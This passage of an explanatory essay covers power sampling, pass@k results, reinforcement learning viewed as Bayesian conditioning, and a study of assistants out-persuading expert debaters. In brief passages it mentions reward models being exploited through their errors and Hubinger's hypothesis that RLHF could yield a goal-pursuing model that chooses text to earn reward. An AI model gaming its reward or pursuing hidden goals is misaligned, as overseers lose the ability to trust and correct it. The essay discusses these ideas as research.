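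Karan and Du also tested general requests, such as writing a film review. A language model compared the answers with GPT-4-turbo's. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 8.59%, while low temperature lowered it to 5.29%. This was their closest test to ordinary writing, and the improvement was small.

Later work has made power sampling more efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that it differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain, so a program can concentrate its rewriting there. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another version that was 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

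But sharpening can't help much when the model rarely finds a good solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of power sampling with the base model Qwen3-4B on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, ordinary and power sampling both scored 10.0%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75% and ordinary sampling 9.58%, a difference of little more than one problem. Always taking the most probable token did almost as well as power sampling. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can have a very high probability, so favouring probable texts brings back some of the repetition.

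### Drawing many samples

The simplest way to beat a model's ordinary samples is to draw many and choose the best. If one in 100 of the model's pages is excellent, 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one excellent page. Someone still has to recognize it, which is easy when the text is a program that has to pass a set of tests, but difficult when it is a novel.

Researchers measure what repeated sampling makes possible with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then

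pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves each problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The second model is far more useful if nobody can check the answers, but the first is better with a reliable checker and enough computing time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to study whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, and training raises the probability of attempts with the right final answer and lowers the probability of the others.

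In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better than the base model with one attempt, but worse with 256. Other models showed the same pattern on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model already tended to write text like them.

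With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was sound, so guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's success.

The evidence that training reduces the range of problems a model can solve is less consistent. After 150 training steps, three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 test problems, and all six did on MATH500. The range seems to stay about the same after short training and to narrow with longer training.

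Karan and Du's results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates existing ability, since power sampling scored nearly as well as reinforcement learning without any training. But the small gains from power sampling on AIME suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". When a program used power sampling only at positions a classifier picked, the base model solved 24.2% of 120 AIME problems within 16 attempts, compared with 30.0% for ordinary sampling.

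*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies more directly, claiming that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easy to hard. It could plausibly help because a model never earns a reward for a hard problem it never solves, and practice on easier problems may make a first success more likely. Yue and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for every kind of reinforcement learning. They suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might add new abilities.

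The distinction between new and existing ability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but only the trained model can do the whole task in practice.

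Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, extends the range of problems the model can solve. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Unlike reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, distillation gives the model examples it might never have produced.

### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

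Reinforcement learning can also be a form of conditioning. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model moves away from the base model, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained, base)

The KL divergence is the average, over texts the trained model writes, of the logarithm of its probability for the text divided by the base model's. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result of this training is

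P*(text) = P(text) × e^(reward / β) / Z

where P is the base model's probability. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof, which consists of rewriting the quantity to be maximized as

β log Z − β × KL(trained, P*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is largest when the trained model equals P*.

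Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula raises the share of correct answers to 86% with β = 0.25 and to 99.96% with β = 0.1. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as likely as another still is. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct.

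Filtering samples with a reliable checker is stronger than conditioning on a prompt, because the checker can reject every wrong answer. In the earlier example of a title that claims to solve a famous problem, only 0.05% of a perfect predictor's samples were genuine solutions, but a program that discarded every rejected draft would find one after about 2,000 drafts on average. Korbak and colleagues point out that discarding unacceptable samples and training with a penalty both approximate the same kind of conditional distribution.

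This interpretation fails without the penalty. The model that maximizes reward would write only the texts with the highest reward, or only one text if there were a single best one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward measured exactly what people want. Developers often leave the penalty out when training models to reason, and Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared algorithms.

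Actual training can also end far from the best possible result. The formula implies that, with a small β, a model would almost always solve any training problem its base model solved even occasionally. But after 450 steps without a penalty, Yue and colleagues' model solved its own training problems only 42.5% of the time, although the base model could solve 67.2% of them within 256 attempts. A small penalty also didn't preserve variety as the formula suggests it should. In a separate comparison, a model trained with a small penalty had about the same pass@1 as a model trained without a penalty, but a much lower pass@128.

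The reward may be wrong. Developers often train a separate model to predict which of two texts people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. This favors texts that the model scores highly, but a text can score highly because of the model's errors.

The formula describes what a trained model writes, but not how the network produces it. Hubinger and colleagues call it "plausible, but uncertain" that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still predicting text, only under a different condition. Training might instead first make the model predict a very helpful person, then discard most of that prediction and keep only the part that pursues a goal. The model would then be choosing text to earn reward, and developers could no longer make it safe by choosing a better condition.

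### Post-trained systems that beat experts

By 2026, post-trained systems were better than experts at some kinds of writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several assistants and people changed opinions on British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an assistant or a person.

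The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated conversation. The assistants raised it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the assistants' average.

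In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other studies in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade.

The assistants' advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the assistants write at about the debaters' length and speed, the assistants' advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate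 claims did.

Per word, then, the assistants were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. That is far better than an average sample of web text, but it doesn't exceed what people can write. A model that predicts what excellent human debaters would write could in principle have the same advantage, because it could produce their arguments much faster than they do. The lead also shrank over the next five to ten months, when the assistants' effect was 1.9 points and the human persuaders' was 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

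The experiment shows that the method of elicitation is important. The researchers told the assistants to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. But they tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show how much of the success came from the prompt, or whether a base model with the same prompt would have beaten the debaters.

The same problem arises in mathematics. Yue and colleagues say large-scale reinforcement learning is the main reason for the rapid progress that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. This training makes correct answers more likely, so a correct proof from such a system doesn't show that anyone could have obtained it from the base model by describing a brilliant mathematician in the prompt.

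It is equally hard to show that prompting would have failed. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, although developers commonly include some. The models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in their tests, while Karan and Du report 49.8% for the same model and test with ordinary sampling, and 62.8% at a low temperature. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from a poor choice of prompt or settings for the base model. A fair test would give the base model the best prompt and sampling method researchers could find, and compare it with its post-trained version on the same task.
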